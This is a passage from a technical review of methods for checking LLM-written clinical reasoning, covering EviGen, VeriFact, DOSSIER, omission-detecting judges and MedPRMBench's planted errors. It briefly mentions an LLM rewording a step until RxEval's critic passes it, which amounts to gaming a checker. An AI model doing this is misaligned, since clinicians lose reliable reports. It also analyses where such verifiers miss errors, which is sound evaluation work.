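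The teachers in MediRec and RES-MR are given the drugs and have to write medical reasons for them, much like a model that has been given a correct hint. The trained models then have to write the same kind of confident explanation without being given the drugs. Neither paper tests whether those explanations influence the models' choices. A simple test would be to delete a fact that the model cites for a drug, along with any repetition of it, and see whether the model still lists the drug.

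### What step-by-step reasoning does to clinical tasks

Writing out the steps doesn't necessarily improve the answer either. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included classifying records, extracting information from notes and answering questions about them. Each model did every task twice, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step first.

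Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. No model gained more than 2.2 points. Weaker models generally lost more, so the newest models may lose very little. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are built to reason before answering, so for them the comparison probably measures the effect of asking for extra explanation.

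These tasks mostly involve reading a record rather than choosing a treatment, which may explain why the result matches MediRec's small loss but not RES-MR's gain. RES-MR also trained its model on rationales, whereas Wu and colleagues only changed the prompt.

In the four models they examined, the loss grew with the length of the reasoning, even though they compared both methods on the same cases. It shrank when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record. Wrong answers more often came with reasoning full of numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. These correlations don't prove that shorter reasoning would help, but a verifier could check the numbers and abbreviations against the record.

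Wu and colleagues then had another LLM, OpenAI's o3, look for errors in the reasoning on three hospital tasks. It flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. By o3's count, Me-LLaMA-70B, a model with extra medical training, left out important facts in 88% of its chains. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of o3's flags for each type of error. That suggests o3 raised few false flags, but it doesn't show how many errors o3 missed, so the true error rates could be higher. The errors the expert noted included treating a patient's past condition as current.

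## How EviGen ties each step to a quotation

A reader can check a reasoning chain much faster if each step quotes the words it relies on. RxEval's chains name the place in the record where a fact should be, but they don't have to quote it. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to quote the record for every point it makes. EviGen predicts whether a patient will die within a year of leaving hospital, or whether a small child will later be diagnosed with autism or ADHD, and then writes a rationale for the prediction. It doesn't prescribe drugs or explain prescriptions, so only its method carries over to prescribing.

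The system has three layers. A small trained model picks out passages of the record that help predict the outcome. An LLM writes a rationale based on those passages and quotes from them. A verifier then flags doubtful steps for a clinician.

### Finding passages that predict the outcome

The children's records average more than 100,000 tokens, and most of that text is unrelated to autism or ADHD. Ordinary retrieval searches long records for passages close in meaning to a written query, such as one about speech delay. Each of EviGen's queries is instead a list of 4,096 numbers that starts out random and changes during training.

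The software cuts the notes into passages of 200 tokens and converts each passage into a list of numbers of the same length, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the descriptions of diagnosis codes. Each query retrieves the four nearest passages and combines them in a weighted average:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot x_{j'})}$$

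Here *q*<sub>i</sub> is the query, *x*<sub>j</sub> is a retrieved passage and *α* is the passage's weight. A predictor estimates the patient's risk from these averages. If more weight on one passage would have improved the estimate, training moves the query towards that passage, so the query later retrieves more passages like it. The idea comes from an earlier system by the same group, described in *IRIS* (Li, Hill and colleagues, 2025). EviGen adds a switch that turns off queries that don't fit the patient.

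EviGen's predictions are better than those of the four LLMs that Li, Burre and colleagues tried, though far from certain. For mortality, EviGen's AUC was 0.871 and the best LLM's was 0.831. For ADHD, the figures were 0.704 and 0.615. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

EviGen then gives each passage an attribution score, which estimates how much that passage raised or lowered the predicted risk. It sends the LLM the five highest-ranked passages, their scores and the predicted risk. The LLM therefore writes its rationale after another model has made the prediction, as RxEval's annotator does after a doctor has placed an order.

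### Splitting the check in two

The rationale has five factors. For each one, the LLM writes a summary, a quotation with the ID of its source note, a sentence or two of reasoning, and the attribution score. A closing paragraph combines the factors.

To measure how faithful the rationales are, Li and colleagues check the quotation against the record and then the reasoning against the quotation. String matching, which compares sequences of characters, handles the first part without an LLM. GPT-4o handles the second part and reads only the rationale, so it doesn't have to search a huge record. The first part tests grounding and the second mostly tests coherence. Each factor has to pass four checks:

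1. The source ID exists in the patient's record.
2. The quotation matches the text of that note.
3. The reasoning follows from the quotation.
4. The factor adds no facts that the quotation lacks.

Two more checks test whether the closing paragraph follows from the factors and whether it relies only on them. With five factors, a rationale has to pass all 22 checks.

The matching is looser than "verbatim" suggests. The program compares each quotation with the best-fitting stretch of the note and accepts it if at least 90% of the characters match. This allows for stray punctuation, but it would also let through a wrong laboratory value. One quotation in the paper's sample rationale reads "Creatinine on admission was 3.8 from baseline 2.5-3.3." If the LLM had written 8.8 instead of 3.8, 53 of the 54 characters would match, for a score of 98%. Dropping "not" from "He did not have evidence of significant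 volume overload on exam" would give a score of about 93%. GPT-4o couldn't catch either error, because it doesn't have the record. An easy fix would be to require every number and negation to match exactly.

### One factor, four checks

The sample rationale is for a man with heart failure and a predicted 88% risk of death within a year. The summary of the first factor includes "recent weight fluctuations and declining exercise tolerance". The quotation is about his daily weights, which varied between 153 and 162 pounds over six months. The reasoning is that both changes may reflect worsening heart failure, which raises the risk of death.

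Suppose the source ID is real and the quotation matches the note. The factor then passes the first two checks, and arguably the third, since swings in weight can be a sign of fluid retention. It should fail the fourth because the quotation doesn't mention exercise tolerance, and that one failure would fail the whole rationale.

EviGen's verifier, which is separate from GPT-4o, flagged this factor as a possible hallucination. The flag doesn't show that the man's exercise tolerance was fine, because the LLM quoted only part of the longer passage it was given, and the missing detail may have been in the rest.

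The verifier passed the other 26 steps, including several with the same kind of gap. The third factor describes the man's kidney disease as stage IV, but its quotation gives only the creatinine values. The fifth is about atrial fibrillation, but its quotation mentions only a pacemaker and an anti-clotting drug. The problem with the fourth is a weak inference. It treats sliding-scale insulin, where the dose depends on each blood sugar reading, as a possible sign of poor diabetes control. The quotation is weak evidence of this because hospitals often put patients on a sliding scale even when their diabetes was well controlled at home.

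### How many rationales pass

For two of the three tasks, the table shows the share of rationales that passed all 22 checks. Each LLM worked from the full record, from passages found by ordinary retrieval, or from EviGen's selection.

| Model | Mortality: full record | Mortality: retrieval | Mortality: EviGen | ADHD: full record | ADHD: retrieval | ADHD: EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% | 13.7% | 58.8% | 0.4% | 14.2% | 26.7% |
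| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.0% | 53.7% | 56.3% | 21.9% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.8% | 43.2% | 52.5% | 3.3% | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 32.0% | 64.6% | 8.2% | 68.7% | 60.8% |

These percentages look low partly because a rationale fails if it misses any one of the 22 checks. If the checks were independent and equally hard, a model that passed each one 98% of the time would produce a fully passing rationale about 64% of the time.

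EviGen did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on ADHD, where 73.1% of rationales passed all the quotation checks with either method. Of those, 94.1% passed the reasoning checks with ordinary retrieval and 83.3% with EviGen. Ordinary retrieval may have done better because it searched for known risk factors, whose link to ADHD is easy to state. A learned query can retrieve a passage that predicts ADHD for no obvious reason, and the LLM then has to come up with a reason.

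With the full record, the main difficulty was copying quotations accurately. Only 24.9% of GPT-4o-mini's mortality rationales passed the quotation checks, but 92.6% of those also passed the reasoning checks. Newer models probably copy much better. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs answer questions from clinical guidelines and quote their sources. Eleven of the models attached an accurate quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The results might be worse on patient records, because hospital notes are less tidy than guidelines.

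The pass rates also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and Li and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with clinicians. In the guideline study, a similar judge agreed closely with two human annotators on whether quotations supported claims. But GPT-4o is instructed not to judge medical correctness, so a rationale can pass all 22 checks and still be medically wrong.

### Better evidence or a better layout

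EviGen changes both the passages that the LLM receives and the way they are laid out. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran a further experiment on the mortality task. The LLM received five passages, chosen either by similarity to the written queries or by attribution score. They came either as one block of text or as EviGen's ranked list, which pairs each reasoning step with one passage and its score. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

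| Passages chosen by | One block of text | One passage per step |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to written queries | 47.3% | 59.9% |
| Attribution score | 57.7% | 64.6% |

Both changes helped, but the layout helped all four models more than the choice of passages did. On average, the layout added 9.7 to 21.2 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 3.4 to 11.6 for the choice of passages. This is encouraging for prescribing because a system like RxEval could give each step its own passage without training a model to select passages.

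The smaller experiment doesn't fully explain the gaps in the main table, where ordinary retrieval supplied up to 32 passages instead of five. With five passages in one block, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate rose from 32.0% to 47.3%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 53.7% to 27.6%. Li and colleagues also supplied the predicted risk in the smaller experiment, so the number of passages may not be the only cause of these changes.

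### Training the verifier on planted errors

EviGen uses a step-level verifier, which MediRec and RES-MR lack. Li and colleagues adapted it from *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, December 2024), which presents a verifier for notes that an LLM writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. Wang, Gao and colleagues treated each sentence and each problem heading as a step, and added steps that score whether the note is complete. They swapped faulty sentences written by an LLM into sound notes and deleted some steps. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to tell the sound steps from the faulty ones.

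The trained model picked out the sound note from corrupted versions in 98.8% of 80 cases. It picked the note that physicians preferred out of three in 56.2% of cases, compared with a third by guessing. Preference depends on style as well as accuracy, so the 56.2% isn't an error-detection rate. Still, it suggests that skill at finding planted errors may not carry over to judging notes as models naturally write them. Wang and colleagues call for large-scale validation to look for overlooked errors.

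For EviGen, GPT-4o-mini planted five kinds of error. The examples below are invented and use the sample patient's kidney factor.

| Error type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A new clinical claim appears | He is on dialysis |
| Factual inaccuracy | A value, date or detail changes | Creatinine of 2.8 instead of 3.8 |
| Unhelpfulness | A specific statement becomes vague | His kidneys may be relevant |
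| Attribution distortion | The score changes size or sign | −0.12 instead of +0.12 |
| Provenance break | The citation points to another note | The ID of an earlier discharge note |

None of these is a faulty inference from correct facts, which was the error in the levofloxacin chain. A verifier trained this way might still catch such an error, but it isn't specifically trained to.

The sound examples may also be flawed. They are rationales from EviGen's own second layer, with every step labelled correct, and the paper doesn't describe filtering out faulty ones. In the mortality task, between 35% and 48% of EviGen's rationales failed at least one of the 22 checks. If the training examples were similar, the verifier was trained to treat many natural faults as sound steps. This might be why it accepted "stage IV" and atrial fibrillation when the quotations didn't support them, though it may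 have found them in the longer passages.

The verifier did very well on planted errors, with a step-level AUC of 0.978 and an F1 of 0.947. When it flagged a step, it named the right type of error 88.2% of the time. These figures don't show separate miss and false-alarm rates.

The raw probabilities needed a large correction first. Li and colleagues converted the model's probability *p* that a step is correct into a calibrated one:

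$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(1.648\,\text{logit}(p) + 10.41\big)$$

The logit turns a probability into an unbounded number, and *σ* turns it back. The verifier flags a step when the calibrated value is below 0.5, which corresponds to a raw probability of only about 0.2%. The researchers fitted the calibration to rationales with planted errors, so the cut-off may be wrong for errors that occur naturally.

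A test on natural rationales gave much weaker results. Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten rationales for each of 300 patients, the verifier ranked them, and the LLM judge checked their reasoning. The rationales ranked last passed 42.3% of the time, against an average of 54.1% for the rest. The verifier was less useful for finding the best rationale, since its top choices passed 56.7% of the time, against an average of 53.0% for all ten. Li and colleagues call the verifier a preliminary screening tool, which seems right.

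EviGen's developers haven't measured how many of its verifier's flags on natural rationales are correct. False flags can be a serious problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited the claims that a different verifier flagged in answers about heart disease and found that only 44.7% to 50.6% were true hallucinations.

EviGen's verifier runs after the rationale is finished, and a flag doesn't trigger a rewrite. The LLM therefore can't keep rewording a step until it passes, which is a risk in RxEval's loop. But the faulty step stays in the rationale, and the clinician has to deal with it. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether the flags help readers, and they suggest building the verifier into the writing loop.

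### Accurate quotations that don't support the whole claim

In the guideline study, Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks, but the quotation gave only the dose, not the starting week. GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins and quoted a sentence that named the drugs without the doses.

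Most of the missing support was in the text the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search the same sections for further evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. They also found that explicitly asking for quotations that cover every part of a claim helped most models, but some support was still missing.

A quotation can also support a claim that another part of the record undermines. An EviGen-style version of the levofloxacin chain could quote the penicillin allergy exactly and leave out the two days of ceftriaxone. String matching would find the allergy in the record, and a judge given only the rationale couldn't detect the omission.

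### Predictive passages as reasons

EviGen chooses passages because they predict the outcome, but a good predictor can be a poor reason. In a well-known example from models that predict deaths from pneumonia, patients with asthma were more likely to survive than other patients. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) explains that this was because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care, not because asthma protected them. Similarly, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour at which a doctor orders a laboratory test sometimes predicts death better than the result does, since tests at unusual hours often mean that someone is worried.

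EviGen's prompt could turn such a pattern into a false explanation. It requires the reasoning to agree with the sign of the attribution score, so if asthma lowered the predicted risk, the LLM would have to write that asthma points to a lower risk of death. The prompt does include a safeguard for passages that are only routine paperwork or template wording. The LLM should describe these as a sign of the patient's engagement with healthcare and stop there.

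The same difficulty would arise if researchers trained the queries to predict drug orders. A penicillin allergy probably predicts levofloxacin well, so the system would select the allergy and quote it accurately, and the LLM could repeat the usual mistake about what the allergy rules out. That passage might correctly explain why a doctor ordered the drug, but it wouldn't show that the drug was justified.

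### What the medical students could judge

Seven medical students rated EviGen's rationales for 20 patients, along with ordinary LLM explanations and the selected passages alone. Six of the seven preferred EviGen. Its average rating was 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the ordinary explanations and 2.71 for the passages alone. The students found the ordinary explanations easier to use and trusted both kinds almost equally (3.12 for EviGen and 3.10 for the ordinary explanations).

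The students couldn't consult the patients' records, so they had to assume that the quotations were accurate and the predictions correct. Their ratings measure how useful the rationales seemed, not whether the quotations helped them find errors. To test that, researchers could plant errors in some rationales, give reviewers the records and a time limit, and count the errors they catch with and without the quotations.

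## How VeriFact checks claims, and why omissions escape

EviGen can match a quotation against its source, but most clinical writing contains no quotations. VeriFact checks ordinary prose by searching the patient record for evidence about each claim. It was built for hospital summaries, but the same method could check the claims in a reasoning chain. It can't find facts that the writer left out, so omissions need a different kind of check.

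### From prose to labelled claims

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe four steps:

1. An LLM splits the text into single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease."
2. It splits the patient's notes in the same way, and the software stores the resulting facts with the type of note, the type of author and the time.
3. For each claim, a search by meaning and shared words retrieves related facts. A second model ranks them, and the best versions of the system keep the top 50.
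4. An LLM judge reads the claim beside those facts, picks a label and explains its choice.

The label is Supported if the record fully backs the claim. It is Not Supported if the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it, and Not Addressed if the record doesn't mention the matter.

In one example, an AI-written summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact was able to label the claim Not Supported because a nurse had written in the notes that the tube was for a procedure.

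The first step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of three conditions. The LLM turned part of this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye. In *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), Gemini split clinical notes into relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact used a Llama 3.1 model both to split text into claims and to judge them.

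### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Each patient had two accounts of their hospital stay, one written by a clinician and one by an LLM. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. The majority label became the reference, and additional physicians settled the 478 statements on which all three disagreed.

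On single claims from the LLM's accounts, clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact agreed with the reference 88.8% of the time. On whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because it was compared with a majority vote, while clinicians were compared with one another individually. If two clinicians each chose correctly between two labels 94% of the time, and erred independently, they would agree only about 89% of the time.

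Despite high overall agreement, the clinicians also often disagreed about the label that matters most, Not Supported. At least one clinician chose it for 3,402 statements, and agreement on these was only 31% to 34%. If those figures are averages over pairs of clinicians, all three chose Not Supported for only about 6% of these statements. The reference labels for unsupported claims are therefore much less reliable than those for supported ones.

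VeriFact labels supported claims well. Its main weakness is labelling claims Not Supported when clinicians labelled them Not Addressed. One of its best versions never used Not Addressed for sentences from the LLM's accounts. The difference matters because a clinician should correct a contradicted claim but might keep a new one that came from talking to the patient. When Chung and colleagues merged the two labels, agreement on the clinicians' own accounts rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%.

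Agreement was still improving at 50 retrieved facts per claim, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. A verifier that retrieves too few facts can reject a true claim because it missed the supporting note, or accept a false claim because it missed the contradicting one.

The final version of the study appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in December 2025. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact's best agreement with clinicians was 93.2%. The dataset's current release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

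Stanford's hospitals already use an adaptation of VeriFact. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, which lets clinicians question an LLM about a patient's record. With the adapted method, they estimated that summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (claims missing from the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradict it). The total is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because VeriFact was poor at distinguishing the two kinds of error.

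Neither number includes omissions, which may be the most common fault. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports a pilot of another tool, in which physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One summary correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk, but a reader could easily have mistaken the reason for the prescription.

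### One prescribing step, three claims

A reasoning chain might include this invented step: "Potassium was 3.0 mmol/L on 6 May because of furosemide, so the patient needed potassium chloride." Furosemide increases urine output and can lower potassium. The first half of the step contains three claims.

| Claim | Where to look | What the record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 3.0 | Laboratory results | Whether the laboratory reported that value |
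| The result was from 6 May | The result's timestamp | Whether the date is right |
| Furosemide caused the low potassium | Medication times and clinicians' notes | Whether the patient took furosemide first, and whether anyone blamed it |

Suppose the patient had also had diarrhoea for three days, which lowers potassium too. The record would show both possible causes but not how much each contributed. An LLM judge might still accept the claim about furosemide because the drug came first and the explanation is familiar. If a doctor had written "low potassium from furosemide", VeriFact could reasonably label the claim Supported, but that would confirm only that a doctor held that opinion.

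Even in the first two claims, the value and the date have to stay together, because splitting them can hide an error. If potassium was 3.0 on 5 May and 3.9 on 6 May, a step that gives the 6 May value as 3.0 is wrong. Its two claims would still pass separately, because the patient did have a potassium of 3.0 and did have a test on 6 May.

A database query can keep them together. *DOSSIER*, an early system by Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024), turns a claim into a query over tables of laboratory results, vital signs and medications. Software first matches the medical terms in the claim to standard codes. An LLM then writes the query from the claim, the codes and the tables' column headings, without receiving any of the patient's data. A simplified query for the potassium claim might be:

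```sql
SELECT value, time FROM labs
WHERE test = 'potassium' AND day = '6 May' AND value = 3.0
```

The database returns the matching rows, which a clinician can read as evidence. Because these rows come straight from the database, the LLM can't invent a laboratory result, though it can still write a bad query. DOSSIER also has a medical knowledge graph, so a claim about "a blood thinner" can match an order for warfarin. The graph might also link furosemide to low potassium, but that would describe the drug in general, not this patient.

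DOSSIER labels each claim True, False or Not Enough Information. Using Claude 2, a model from 2023, it correctly labeled 75.1% of 4,250 claims built from templates for 100 MIMIC-III admissions. Without the term matching and the knowledge graph, accuracy was 55.0%. Fewer than 3% of its queries failed to run, so most of its errors came from queries that ran but led to the wrong answer.

For example, if the laboratory had reported 3.9 on 6 May, the query above would return no rows, which DOSSIER's rules treat as Not Enough Information. To find the contradiction, the query would have to retrieve every potassium result from that day and then compare the values.

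### What happens when a fact is missing

VeriFact and DOSSIER both start from a claim. If the writer leaves out a fact, there is no claim about it and so nothing to search for. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact doesn't address omissions.

An LLM judge that can read the whole source could in principle notice an omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. The judge read a transcript and a note, as it might when checking an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

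The researchers couldn't use clinicians' notes as the reference, because all 98 they audited differed from their transcripts in some important way. So they had an LLM list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and repaired the note to match it. Then they made one change to each copy of the repaired note, removing, adding or altering a fact.

Removing a fact completely was hard because notes often state the same fact more than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. The evaluation used 495 of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The consultations were simulated or written for research, so no real patients were involved.

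The eight judge designs combined three choices. Each judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it ran either once or eight times.

Fox and colleagues first measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the faulty note below the matching sound note, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs never asked about missing facts, but even the four that did scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

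In practice, a judge has no sound version of the same note to compare with. When notes were judged one at a time, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The designs that used yes-or-no questions about missing facts flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of sound ones.

Part of this weakness comes from the test's settings, which made the judges answer without reasoning first, to match the cost and speed of typical monitoring. When one plain scoring judge could reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out part of the benchmark. A Gemini judge with a similar prompt flagged about 20% of the faulty notes with a false-alarm rate below 4%. Stronger models may therefore do better, though both judges were still much better at detecting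 added or altered content.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning one open question into many narrow ones. Their pipeline lists the important facts in the transcript, about 38 per consultation, without seeing the note. It grades how serious omitting each fact would be, then checks whether the fact is in the note. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

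The second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, which an automated prompt optimiser produced. With this prompt, the judge lists the facts and then checks them, but the prompt worked only when the judge was allowed to reason. The method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

The table compares these methods with the best scoring design, on the benchmark and on 261 notes from three commercial AI scribes. A separate panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the commercial notes and found no fault in the other 174.

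| Method | Benchmark: omissions flagged | Benchmark: false alarms | Commercial notes: omissions flagged | Commercial notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring design | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline, one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

This is a real improvement on the benchmark, but the miss rates are still 75% for the pipeline and 63% for the single prompt. The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note ($0.45 against $0.046), but it identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score.

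The list accounted for only part of the improvement. On the held-out pairs, an ordinary judge's paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it received the list but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on every fact, reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the information because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, averaging caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

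The thresholds didn't carry over to the commercial notes, which tended to lack more facts than the benchmark's sound notes did. Some of the "false alarms" there may be genuine omissions that the panel missed. When Fox and colleagues changed the single prompt to flag scores below 8, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They didn't adjust the pipeline's threshold, so its best setting for real notes is unknown. The pipeline's explanations were fairly accurate, though. In 34 of the 45 faulty notes it flagged, it named a fact that the panel had also found missing, judging by the overlap in wording.

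These results need independent confirmation. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline, and no outside clinician has labelled the benchmark's omissions. Fox and colleagues have released the benchmark and prompts, so other researchers can test the results.

Listing facts also can't replace a check like VeriFact's. The pipeline's paired discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.66, because an invented statement doesn't remove any real fact. A system that needs to catch both omissions and added or altered content should run both checks.

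### A contraindication that the chain leaves out

VeriFact could label every claim Supported in an enoxaparin chain that omits the patient's severe kidney impairment, or in a levofloxacin chain that omits the earlier ceftriaxone. Detecting either omission would require a list of facts to look for.

Fox and colleagues' method has to be adapted for prescribing. A consultation note should contain most of the important facts from one conversation, whereas a useful chain should leave out nearly all of the thousands of measurements a hospital record may contain. The list of facts to check for therefore has to depend on the drug. For enoxaparin, a system could take the contraindications and dosing warnings from the drug's label, search the record for each one, and check whether the chain deals with those it finds. DOSSIER-style queries could look for kidney tests and other drugs, and a search of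 the notes could look for past reactions.

The system should build this list before it reads the chain, so that a persuasive argument can't influence what it looks for. It should act on each missing fact separately, because if it averaged over 20 checks, a chain that covered everything except the kidneys would score 95%. In the rubric that Fox and colleagues used, leaving out a drug allergy, interaction or contraindication counts as critical.

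A chain shouldn't pass merely because it mentions a contraindication. It could list "chronic kidney disease" as background in its first step and not use it when choosing the drug. Fox and colleagues met a similar problem when they removed the main statement of a fact but left a second one elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A checker for prescribing chains should check whether the chain explains why enoxaparin is acceptable despite the kidney impairment.

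Another way to get the list is to ask clinicians. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians chose three facts that each patient's discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a change of treatment. An LLM could suggest candidates, but the physicians made the final choice. Ten LLMs then voted on whether an AI-written summary contained each fact.

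This worked well in a small test of 30 patients and 90 facts. The researchers compared the LLMs' vote with the majority view of seven physicians, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the vote scored 0.81 and a single physician averaged 0.67. For those written with DeepSeek-R1, the vote scored 0.75, only slightly above a single physician. The checks also showed that the summaries left out many key facts. GPT-4o included only 48% of them when it wrote a summary from a single prompt, and 65% when it built the summary note by note.

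In prescribing, a pharmacist could choose the key facts once for each drug and reuse them for every patient. For enoxaparin, these might be kidney function, past reactions to heparin and active bleeding. This approach can't detect the omission of a fact nobody chose, a weakness Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. For example, a spinal injection can cause dangerous bleeding around the spinal cord in someone taking enoxaparin, but a check limited to those three facts would not detect that the reasoning had left out a planned injection.

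## How often verifiers find a wrong step in MedPRMBench

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plants 14 kinds of error, including skipped safety checks, in reasoning about medical questions. It has 6,500 test questions, each with a sound chain of reasoning and a corrupted one, and labels for all 113,910 steps. Researchers can therefore count how many wrong steps a verifier misses and how many sound ones it flags. Chen and colleagues don't report either count for RxEval's critic. The questions aren't about hospital prescribing, but several of the planted errors could easily occur there.

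### Training a model to score steps

A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, reads a question and a chain and gives each step a score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the chance that the step is correct. Developers usually put a marker after each step and compare how strongly the model predicts a plus sign or a minus sign there. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

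where *K* is the number of steps, *r*<sub>i</sub> is the score for step *i*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it is wrong. Confident mistakes cost the most.

Paying experts to label each step is expensive, so some developers have another model finish the chain several times from each step, and count the step as sound if any attempt reaches the right answer. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Med-PRM* that this penalises good early steps on hard questions, where every attempt may fail because of a later mistake. The method can presumably reward bad steps too, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

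Yun and colleagues used an LLM judge to label the steps, giving it the question, the right answer and passages retrieved from sources such as clinical guidelines. They then trained Med-PRM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on those labels. Med-PRM also receives retrieved passages when it scores a new chain, but not the right answer. Having the answer may have made the judge more likely to accept faulty steps that led to it, as with RxEval's critic.

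Med-PRM helped to choose between answers on MedQA, the set of exam-style questions. Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.8% of the time on a single try and 74.9% by majority vote over many tries. Weighting each vote by Med-PRM's score raised accuracy to 78.2%. This gain doesn't show how many wrong steps Med-PRM catches, because a chain of reasoning can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer.

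### How the errors get into the chains

Zheng and colleagues drew on seven existing sets of questions, mostly taken from exams and published case reports. The case reports, which supply 57% of the test questions, came with written reasoning. LLMs wrote the reasoning for the other questions, and the researchers kept what reached the right answer. An LLM then rewrote each piece of reasoning to insert one to three types of error. A program compared the original with the rewrite and marked every changed step as wrong, and physicians reviewed the result.

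These six types matter most for prescribing. The examples come from the paper's definitions.

| Error type | What the LLM does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed safety check | Removes the check | High-dose anti-inflammatory painkillers for a patient on warfarin |
| Missing prerequisite | Deletes a step that later steps need | A scan with contrast dye, with no mention of kidney function |
| Invented finding | Adds a fact that the question lacks | "Creatinine is normal" when the question gives no creatinine |
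| Altered number | Changes a value or calculation | Milligrams confused with micrograms |
| Ignored patient context | Applies knowledge about other patients | An adult dose for a child |
| False medical fact | Replaces a correct fact | Amoxicillin despite a documented penicillin allergy |

One test question is about a man on clozapine, an antipsychotic, who gets an itchy rash when he is hot. The original chain includes a reason for excluding exercise-induced anaphylaxis. In the corrupted chain, the rash is assumed to be harmless because it clears up quickly, so anaphylaxis is never properly considered. In another question, the LLM changed the size of a lesion from 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm, which made a different bone tumour seem more likely.

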